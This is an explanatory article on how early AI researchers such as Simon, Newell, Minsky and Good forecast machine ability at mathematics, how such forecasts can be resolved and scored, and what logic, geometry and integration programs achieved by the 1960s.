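# Early predictions that AI would match college students at mathematics, and how forecasts of AI have fared since the 1950s

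## What exactly does a prediction about machines and mathematics claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Its researchers have forecast their progress from the start, often using mathematics as the measure. In the 1950s and 1960s, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and other founders of the field predicted that machines would soon match people at mathematics and most other intellectual work; others doubted it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) follows the history of AI in mathematics as far as November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Comparing the old predictions with this result does not settle whether they were right, because "mathematics"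 covers several different abilities, and a prediction can leave open which of them is meant, how well the machine must perform, and by when.

### Computers and AI in the mid-1950s

A computer of the time filled a room and mostly did arithmetic. The IBM 701, an early mass-produced machine for scientific work, had 73,728 bits of memory, which is about nine kilobytes, or a few pages of text. *AI prediction case study 1*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, contrasts this figure with the far greater complexity of the brain. Programmers wrote a rule for every situation, and the machine followed it.

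The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which sought $13,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation towards a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped for "a significant advance" that summer on at least one of several problems, including the use of language and the forming of abstractions. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

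The individual research plans that McCarthy and colleagues attached were more cautious. Shannon counted proving theorems, writing music and playing chess among the most advanced human thought activities, and proposed to start with something much simpler. Rochester wanted a machine that would show originality in solving problems. He expected success eventually, but could not tell "how many years or generations it would take".

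### Five kinds of mathematical work

Shannon's example was proving theorems, which is only one of the things that mathematicians and their students do. A machine can excel at one of these tasks and be useless at another.

Numerical calculation starts from numbers and ends with a number, as in 4,738 + 2,964 = 7,702. A pocket calculator does this without error but does no other mathematics. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have shown almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of random numbers, with a hundred pairs for each length from one digit to a hundred. Systems of that generation had won medals at international mathematics competitions, but most of the models tested made a noticeable share of errors at twenty digits, and accuracy fell further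 as the numbers grew. More than half of each model's mistakes came from misaligning columns or carrying incorrectly. One model that could write and run short programs did much better, because the program did the adding.

Symbolic manipulation works on formulas. The standard example is symbolic integration, which means finding the formula for an integral, as calculus students do, instead of computing its numerical value. For the area under the curve x·eˣ between 0 and 1, a numerical program returns 1. A symbolic program returns (x − 1)eˣ, a formula that gives the area between any two points. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) reports that the program RUBI, which applies stored integration rules, fails on only 134 of the 72,401 integrals in its own test collection. A program's own collection tends to be an easy test for it, and elsewhere in the same study the widely used package SymPy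 stopped without an answer on 2,431 integrals, typically within seconds. Still, few calculus students would come near RUBI's record, though RUBI cannot read English. Symbolic programs and language models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing AI systems), includes an integral that standard algebra packages could not solve. After the language model GPT-4o simplified it by a substitution, the package Mathematica could solve it.

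A word problem is written in ordinary language. For example, an empty tank holds 40 litres, a tap adds 3 litres a minute and a crack loses 1. How long does the tank take to fill? Any calculator can divide 40 by 2, but someone has to work out that this is the calculation needed. A language model may choose the right calculation immediately but, in a problem with longer numbers, get the multiplication wrong. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that scores on word problems mix understanding, planning and computation, which makes progress hard to measure because a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three.

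Proving a stated theorem means giving an argument that covers every case. For example, checking with a calculator that two odd numbers add up to an even one, even for a million pairs, leaves infinitely many pairs unchecked. A proof covers them all: any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Machines have proved theorems in narrow areas for decades. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean (roughly, that a short list of axioms is enough to pin down the algebra of logic), a question open since the 1930s. Liu describes EQP's method as exhaustive symbolic search, and the program could not have solved the leaking tank problem.

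Recent systems handle a much wider range of problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven of the problems, expert referees accepted a proof from at least one system with at most minor revisions. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The last kind of work is finding new results worth proving. In the eighteenth century, Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler looked at sums such as 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7 and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can easily print true statements such as 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, but it is difficult to choose the ones people will want. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) hold that most of the important parts of modern research consist of working out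 what the question is and building a framework for answering it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on earlier ideas from William Thurston and Richard Hamilton.

Programs that invent concepts and propose conjectures go back to the 1970s, as *MECA* (2026) recounts, though most current systems for mathematics start from a target that people supply. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), AI agents now produce ideas, conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them. The worth of this output is harder to measure, and in June 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for an experiment to test whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. People may therefore disagree about whether a forecast about this kind of work has come true even with all the evidence in front of them, which is not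 a problem for a forecast about integration.

Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, so what remained was to prove or refute it. A proof therefore bears directly on predictions that machines will prove theorems, but only indirectly on predictions that they will become complete mathematicians.

### The parts of a forecast

A capability forecast is a statement that machines will be able to do a named task, to a named standard, by a named date. The standard, or threshold, is the performance a machine must reach for the forecast to count as fulfilled. A careful forecaster adds a probability. It is easy to leave out one of these parts. The Dartmouth proposal has a date, the end of the summer, but no clear standard, because "a significant advance" could mean anything from a promising sketch to a working program.

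Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, illustrates the same difficulty with a template in which "some" occurs eight times: at some point soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and how ambitiously the blanks are filled in determines whether the forecast changes little for mathematicians or means the profession can hardly carry on as it is. Most of the blanks concern the threshold, which is where two people who think they agree about a forecast are most likely to mean different things.

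A prediction that a machine will be "as good as a college student at mathematics" by a certain year can mean different things depending on the test. If the student is average and the test is a first-year calculus final, a program that does little besides symbolic manipulation might pass, because that is much of the exam. In a course on proofs, the same student has to write arguments that a grader can follow and check, and the same program would score nothing.

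A stronger prediction is that a machine will match the best student in the country on the Putnam, a yearly competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Its problems call for ingenuity that most mathematics students do not have. Liu argues that competitions are still a sheltered form of the subject: the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of old problems to train on. Research offers none of these, so a machine could beat every undergraduate at the Putnam and still be little help with an open question.

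Whether a machine fulfills a prediction also depends on how reliably it must answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Their average fell to 86% on a stricter measure, how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The drop can be much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

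The fall would be larger if errors were random. A model that is right 98% of the time would then answer sixteen questions in a row correctly in only 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, of attempts. The best models beat that figure because their errors cluster on particular questions. The human volunteers, who answered one question from each group once, were right 91% of the time, and nobody tested them for sixteen correct answers in a row. A forecaster who requires perfect consistency may be asking for more than a college student can do.

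Predictions also differ in how many different problems a machine must solve. News that AI has settled a famous conjecture shows that a machine can do this, but not how often it fails. To estimate the rate, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) drew one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers and prompted OpenAI's GPT models to settle them. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, of which 84% held up when a language model reviewed them, or slightly more than half of the sample. On these figures, it is true that AI can settle open conjectures, but not that it can settle nine in ten of them.

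Finally, a forecaster should say what help the machine is allowed. The addition experiment gave very different results depending on whether the machine could run a program, much as a calculus final does depending on whether students can use a calculator.

### Verdicts and scores

Deciding whether a forecast came true, under stated rules, is its resolution. Knowledge of what happened later makes this harder than it sounds. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh warn that people misremember their own failed predictions as correct ones, and they recommend going by the words as the forecaster wrote them at the time and ignoring later explanations. On that basis a forecast can receive one of five verdicts:

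- On time: a machine reached the threshold by the deadline or, if the forecaster named a single year, close to that year.
- Late: a machine reached it, but after the date.
- Early: a machine reached it clearly before the time the forecaster expected. This suits forecasts of a particular year, and also claims that no machine would manage something before a certain year. Someone who says "within ten years" is simply on time if it takes three.
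- Not yet: no machine had reached the threshold by early December 2026. If the deadline has passed, the forecast has already failed.
- Too vague to judge: the wording leaves the task, the threshold or the date so open that fair-minded readers could reach opposite verdicts.

Forecasts that give probabilities can be graded more finely than right or wrong, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI will win a certain competition by a certain year, another gives 60%, and the AI wins, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the AI had lost, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores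 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Squaring the error achieves this. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score on average. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the figures above.

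A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a forecaster who says 10% can judge the odds correctly and still score 0.81 when the event happens. Only an average over many forecasts separates skill from luck. The method also requires a stated probability, which forecasters of AI in the 1950s and 1960s seldom gave, so most of their predictions can only be given a verdict, not a score.

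## What did Minsky and his contemporaries predict?

Several of the best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s read differently in full than in the one-line versions people usually quote. For example, a famous sentence about what machines would be able to do comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Minsky denied making the most specific prediction that a journalist attributed to him.

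### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made the most specific forecasts. On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how much stock a factory should hold. In the published version of the address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they explain that the content was their joint work, so the predictions belong to both men even though the text uses "I".

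The predictions rest on an argument about management. In long extracts that the economics blog Conversable Economist published in 2020, Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. He argued that most executive decisions are different. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and someone judging a school system has only a vague goal to judge it by. Most practical problems have no workable algorithm, but people solve them using heuristics, which are plausible but fallible rules. Simon said that researchers now had the elements of a theory of how people do this and could write heuristic programs, which use such rules to choose their next step instead of trying every possibility.

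The evidence was thin, and Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". The example with the fullest published description was a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw that searched for proofs of theorems. Simon stressed that it found proofs rather than just checking them, which would have been easy. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play basic chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music using what Simon believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and a judge he considered competent found the result interesting.

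On the strength of these programs, and of the speed of research, Simon predicted that within ten years, which means by November 1967:

- a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value;
- psychologists would put most of their theories in the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

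The blog's extract of the last prediction breaks off at "qualitative statements", and almost any theory in psychology would fulfill that shortened version. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, gives the complete sentence, in which the statements have to be about the characteristics of computer programs.

The theorem prediction requires a program to both find an important theorem and prove it. Proving a theorem that someone else had proposed would meet only half of the prediction, and Simon did not say who would decide whether a theorem was important. The chess prediction has a much clearer threshold. It also meant more to AI researchers than a games result would today. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the young scientists of the time believed great chess playing contained the essence of human intellectual behaviour.

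Simon's two grounds, existing programs and the pace of research, are good reasons to expect progress but weaker reasons to predict a date. To predict when a program will become world champion, a forecaster also needs some idea of how much harder that is than knowing the basics of chess, and nobody had one in 1957.

Simon then made a much broader claim. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is a forecast of human-level AI, a machine that can do essentially all intellectual tasks as well as people. Critics who hold it to the ten-year deadline of his other predictions are adding a date that Simon didn't give. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project,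 a research and grant-making organisation, finds it unclear what Simon meant. He thinks the claim sounds like an expectation for the next few decades when read alongside the ten-year predictions.

Simon never disowned the four predictions. In a 1998 email exchange, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave the reference, recommended reading the whole article, and called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons.

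### Bellman's objection

Within months, the address drew an attack from Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming, a method for solving a large problem in stages. His letter to the journal, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, begins by advising anyone who would like to be honoured as a prophet in their own time and country to follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The advice is sarcastic, but a prediction that something will never happen is riskier, because it could be proved wrong any day, while someone who predicts that it will happen can always ask for more time.

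Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Bellman also thought it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words meant when applied to machines.

In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) understood their critic to be charging that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and promised to answer all three charges. They defended their choice of verbs, writing that they had offered no special explanation because they meant exactly what people mean when they apply these words to humans.

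This meant that a program that searched for proofs now had to count as thinking in the full human sense. But that has little bearing on the four predictions, because none of them depends on whether machines think. Even if Bellman was right that the language was careless, a reader can still check whether a computer held the chess title in 1967.

### Good's artificial brain

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was unusual in attaching a margin of error to his dates. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build the machine within a century, which Good considered "odds on", or more likely than not. He imagined it would cost around $100 million. He thought such a machine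 could help to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that machines would take over the problems of science and technology.

Good explained his reasoning more fully in 1962. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million in human form, so most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's intelligence after that would mainly take many times more money, and going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. People would then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor.

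The argument depends on the assumption that whatever took longest to evolve will also be hardest to engineer. Even if that is true, it implies only an order of difficulty, not a year. Good still gave an estimate of 1978, "for what it is worth". He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, with an error of 1 either way in the exponent, which is about $500 million with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

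In 1965 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and thought it "more probable than not" that people would build one in the twentieth century. His central estimate moved from 1978 to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, between 1962 and 1970, a delay of sixteen years in eight. The predictions describe slightly different machines, but each machine was supposed to be good enough to take over science.

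Good came closest of the period's forecasters to giving the probabilities that a Brier score requires. But "odds on" and "more probable than not" mean only that he put the chance above 50%, so he might have meant 55% or 95%.

### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the sentence comes from a discussion of how people and machines would divide work, and that Simon expected plenty of work to remain for people. Writers often quote the sentence without that context, as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, which is how it reads by itself.

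Simon's argument depends on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively most productive. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either type 50 letters or repair 2 pumps, while a person can type 5 letters or repair 1 pump. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to repair one pump, the machine could type 25 letters, while the person could type only 5, so the firm gets more done if the machine types and the person repairs pumps.

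On this basis, and after what he called "some armchair analysis", Simon predicted that the jobs best suited to people in 1980 would be those that called for flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. He also listed some kinds of problem solving that follow no set program, and services that require meeting face to face. In organisations, people would do somewhat less of the daily work and spend more of their time maintaining the system that did it.

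Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. The passage only partly supports this. Simon said that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, but that people would "economically" still have jobs. Both can be true because, as the pump example shows, people can keep a comparative advantage over a machine that beats them at everything. His qualification rules out the popular reading, in which machines replace everyone by 1980, but it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. The better evidence for Muehlhauser's view is that the list includes problem solving, which suggests that Simon expected machines to remain relatively weak at some of the work that takes the most thought.

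### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky's general forecasts were less specific than Simon's. In 1961, in a statement that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed that Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Minsky was 33 and lived until 2016, so on a literal reading the deadline was 55 years away. He also wrote only that machines "may" surpass us, so the statement would not be false if they didn't.

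Minsky was more definite in 1967. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this between 1992 and 1997. "Few" and "substantially" are somewhat vague, but this is a real forecast, and Minsky published it himself. In the same passage, he counted machines that already handled abstract, non-numerical mathematical problems among the "beginnings" of the new technology.

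At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1954 machine, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. He was prepared to bet that with the right program it could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Laboratories who had told the audience he was no expert on computers, called these "nice bets" and asked how long he would have to wait. "Will I live so long?" John McCarthy had already told Pierce that his picture of computers was static and almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted.

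### Did Minsky name a date for college mathematics?

In the statements Muehlhauser collected, Minsky never predicted that machines would match college students at mathematics by a certain year. When he compared machines with students, in the best-known articles and in later interviews, he was describing programs that already existed.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his long survey of the field published in January 1961, Minsky says that his purpose is "not to guess about what the future may bring". He did believe that the world was about to enter an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and might well dominate. He was also confident that people would "sooner or later" be able to build programs with great problem-solving ability, but the survey gives no date.

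Minsky was restrained about mathematics. He described the theorems that machines had proved so far as "of rather undistinguished character". He thought a program for real mathematical problems would have to combine the efficient proof methods of the logician Hao Wang with the heuristics of Newell, Shaw and Simon. His bibliography lists James Slagle's thesis, then in preparation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on a program for integration problems in "Freshman Calculus". Slagle later compared his program with a good college freshman, but he was rating a finished program on one task rather than making a prediction.

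Minsky made a similar comparison in his article for Scientific American's *Information* (1966), a special issue on computers. He wrote that Student, a program by Daniel Bobrow of MIT that solved algebra problems stated in English, "probably surpasses the average person" at such problems. Bobrow believed that with a larger computer memory he could make it understand most of the problems in a first high school algebra textbook. This is a prediction of sorts, but it is Bobrow's and has no deadline. Minsky also named theorem-proving and translation as areas where progress had fallen well short of what people had hoped.

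The magazine later reprinted another passage of the article under the title *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. In it, Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not improve itself, but he thought the programs of the time were "not quite smart enough" and did not say when that would change.

In a 2011 interview for Web of Stories, a collection of filmed recollections, Minsky arranged the early programs by school level. Researchers had started with calculus, then generally a college subject, moved on to high school algebra, and only then reached elementary geometry, so that "evolution seemed to be going backwards". In the same series, he put Bobrow's program at the level of the ninth or tenth grade, comparable to "typical not very good students in high school". That sounds less impressive than his 1966 verdict, but both can be true if the average adult has forgotten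 most of the algebra that a weak student is just learning.

Minsky is not known to have forecast when machines would match college students at mathematics. Someone could wrongly attribute such a forecast to him by combining the existence of a college calculus program in the early 1960s with his expectation that machines would take over most of intellectual life within a generation. He may still have made one in a forgotten lecture or newspaper interview, but nobody can decide whether it came true without knowing its wording and date.

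### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The shortest deadline attributed to Minsky appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that it would take "from three to eight years" to produce a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell jokes, then educate itself to genius level within months. This forecast put human-level AI between 1973 and 1978.

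Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites the historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who both report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal when the article appeared, though in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He said his real position had been "realism", as in McCarthy's remark that with hard work we would have an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

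Minsky's denial is well documented, but the evidence for the alternative he offered is weaker. The earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy is from 1977, when McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years and said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The earliest sign of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. Allowing for four centuries is also hard to reconcile with what Minsky published in 1967, when he was convinced of success within a generation.

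Darrach was not a careful reporter. He misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without any direction from earth. According to Crevier, it could barely manage a straight corridor. The article opens with Darrach watching Shakey roll down a hallway, find a block on a platform and push it off. But McCorduck records that Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the laboratory was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. If Raphael remembered correctly, Darrach had not seen the scene he described.

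There is some evidence on the other side. Darrach says he checked the prophecy with other AI researchers, that many found Minsky's timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common answer. This cannot corroborate the quotation, since it comes from the same reporter, but other sources show that short deadlines were common at the time. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible then. Good made his estimate of about 1994 in the same year the article appeared.

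In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. An optimist of the time might well have said fifteen or twenty years. Three to eight years was extreme even by those standards, and much shorter than the generation Minsky had allowed in 1967. It is fairer to judge him by the 1967 statement. Darrach also attributes to him the line that if we are lucky the machines "might decide to keep us as pets", which should be treated with the same caution.

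### Caution inside the field

Other researchers expected useful machines soon but did not expect them to think on their own. In 1960, the year of Simon's twenty-year claim, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis." The paper predicted a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work needed to reach insights and decisions.

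Muehlhauser quotes Licklider citing a study group on future research for the US Air Force, which estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500". The study group chose the same year as Simon for a much less demanding milestone, because a machine can solve many military problems and still be unable to do most jobs.

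Minsky ended his 1961 survey by discussing the new time-sharing systems, which let people work with a large computer in real time. He expected such "thinking aids" to contribute to the advance towards artificial intelligence, and perhaps to dominate it for a time. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with Minsky and McCarthy, openly doubted in the early 1960s that machines would soon rival people.

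Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how soon researchers would reach human-level AI. He suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected it. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that he categorized, only five were made by the first AI scientists before 1971. Simon, Newell, Minsky and Good were prominent enough that people remember their forecasts, but those forecasts are poor evidence of what the average AI researcher expected.

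## What mathematics could programs do by the end of the 1960s?

By the end of the 1960s, programs could prove theorems in elementary logic and school geometry, solve the kinds of integrals found in calculus exams, and answer some algebra problems stated in English. Each program did only one of these things. When Simon announced his ten-year predictions in 1957, only the logic program existed. The others followed over the next decade, and Minsky's doctoral students wrote three of them.

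### The Logic Theorist

In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) recounts how they wrote the program, the Logic Theorist, in a notation that no machine could read, and tested it by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students act out the instructions. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw then rewrote it for the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation, where it produced its first machine proof in August 1956.

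The program searched for proofs in propositional logic, which deals with "not", "or" and "implies". Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logical axioms. The program started from the theorem it was trying to prove and worked backwards. It first checked whether replacing the letters in an axiom or earlier theorem with other expressions would produce the target. If not, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the target, so that only A remained to prove. It could also try to derive "p implies r" from "p implies q" and "q implies r".

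Theorem 2.01 states that if p implies not-p, then not-p. Replacing p with not-p in the axiom "if p or p, then p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", and the theorem follows.

The Logic Theorist, running on the JOHNNIAC, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For each theorem it could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. It also found a proof of a later theorem, 2.85, that was shorter and more direct than the one in the book. Simon showed this proof to Russell, who "responded with delight". A 1958 working paper on the proof lists "L. T." as its first author, ahead of Newell, Shaw and Simon.

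Moews repaired the code that Newell and Simon published in 1956 and ran it, probably for the first time on any machine. The repairs were not trivial, because the program had no way of printing a proof it had found, and one routine could run forever by replacing a letter with an expression containing the same letter. The repaired program proved 40 of the 52 theorems, two more than the later version run on the JOHNNIAC. This doesn't show that the earlier version was better, because nobody knows what time and memory limits applied on the JOHNNIAC. In May 1956 Newell and Simon had reported that, judging by their simulations, the program would prove the chapter's theorems. In Moews's test, it proved about three-quarters of those tried.

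### Wang's faster programs

Hao Wang soon showed that a machine could prove these theorems much more easily than the Logic Theorist had. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for the IBM 704 that proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Most of that time went on reading the input and printing the results, and the proving took under half a minute. The Logic Theorist had needed 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, and had spent 23 minutes on theorem 2.31 before giving up. Wang (1960) reports in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that his program proved them in about three and six seconds respectively. It also proved all of the more than 200 propositional theorems in the book's first five chapters in 37 minutes, of which less than three were spent on proving. Wang used a different computer, so the times are not a comparison of the methods alone, but the Logic Theorist's methods could not have proved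 theorem 2.13 even on a better computer.

Wang's method leaves nothing to choose. The program writes what it may assume on the left and what it has to show on the right, then removes the logical words one at a time according to fixed rules. Theorem 2.45 says that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P":

1. The program starts with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right.
2. It drops the "not" from the left-hand formula and moves the rest across, leaving nothing on the left, and "not P" and "P or Q" on the right.
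3. It drops the other "not" in the same way, which puts P on the left.
4. It splits "P or Q" into P and Q.

P is now on both sides, which proves the theorem. If the two sides had no letter in common, the statement would be false and the remaining letters would give a counterexample. Each step removes a logical word, so the program always stops with a proof or a disproof.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended their heuristic approach by pointing to an automatic procedure that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked an especially inefficient procedure for the comparison. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had failed to kill it even with one. He also disliked the word "heuristic", which he thought often meant only a partial method that might not work.

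The Logic Theorist used a more elaborate method than the task required because Newell, Shaw and Simon offered it as a model of how people solve problems, and they wanted proofs of the kind that Whitehead and Russell wrote. Wang's program took only the statements of the theorems from *Principia Mathematica* and made no attempt to prove them in the book's style, as the logician Martin Davis (2011) notes in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* Wang's results therefore did not undermine the Logic Theorist as a theory of human thinking, but they made it much weaker evidence that machines were becoming good at mathematics, since a simple procedure did better on the same test.

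Wang also wrote a program for logic that includes "all" and "some", for which no procedure can settle every question. In about an hour, it proved about 85% of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia*. Wang was surprised to find that all these theorems belong to a simple part of the subject where a procedure does exist. Another of his programs generated its own statements, tested about 14,000 in an hour and stored about 1,000 as theorems worth keeping. Wang called this result disappointing, because his crude rules for recognising trivial theorems let most of them through.

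Wang still thought that work of this kind could lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future", though he named no date. In public he was more guarded. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, a report on two lectures he gave in 1960, quotes him as saying that results had been "slight so far, but better than I expected". By then IBM's Stretch computer had proved 376 theorems from *Principia* in nine minutes, after he had spent seven hours coding them.

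### Gelernter's geometry prover

In 1959 Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM had a program that proved theorems like those in high school geometry textbooks, for which they had no fast procedure like Wang's. Like the Logic Theorist, the program worked backwards from the theorem, but it also used a diagram, which the programmers supplied as a list of coordinates.

Suppose the program had to prove that two line segments were equal. One way was to show that they were matching sides of two congruent triangles, but a figure with a dozen lines could contain many pairs of triangles to try. The program measured each pair in the diagram and threw out those that were plainly not congruent, which kept it from trying to prove things that were false. It still had to prove that a remaining pair was congruent, because two lengths may be equal in one drawing by coincidence.

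The geometry prover came before the calculus and algebra programs, contrary to Minsky's later recollection that researchers started with calculus and worked their way down to geometry.

### How SAINT solved an integral

*A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) describes an integration program called SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator). Slagle's comparison of SAINT with a good college freshman is the first documented claim that a program performed at college level.

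Symbolic integration suits a heuristic program because it involves some guessing. Differentiation, the reverse operation, has a rule for every combination of the usual functions. But a student integrating a formula must often choose among several tricks, and a poor choice can make the problem harder.

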